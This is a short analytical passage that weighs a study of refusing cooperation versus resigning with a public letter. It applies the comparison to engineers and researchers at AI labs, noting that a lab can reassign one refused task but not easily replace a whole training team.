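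The study seems to favour refusing the work over resigning with a public letter, but its percentages are only correlations, and they rest on few cases because changes of loyalty were rare. People may refuse to cooperate mainly when they already have enough support to win, while those in a weaker position can only complain.

The comparison with AI labs is loose for other reasons too. If judges refuse to approve an unlawful order, the government may have nobody else to approve it, but a lab can usually give a refused task to another engineer. A government that ignores its courts also breaks rules most citizens recognise, whereas a lab that trains a more powerful model is probably acting within the law.

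A researcher who resigns from a lab and says why is both speaking out and ceasing to cooperate, so her resignation does not fit neatly into either category. A lab can easily replace one pretraining researcher such as Coxon, so almost all of his effect came from what he said. But if the only ten people who understood a lab's training system left together, the lab would have to stop or slow down whether or not anyone read their resignation letter.
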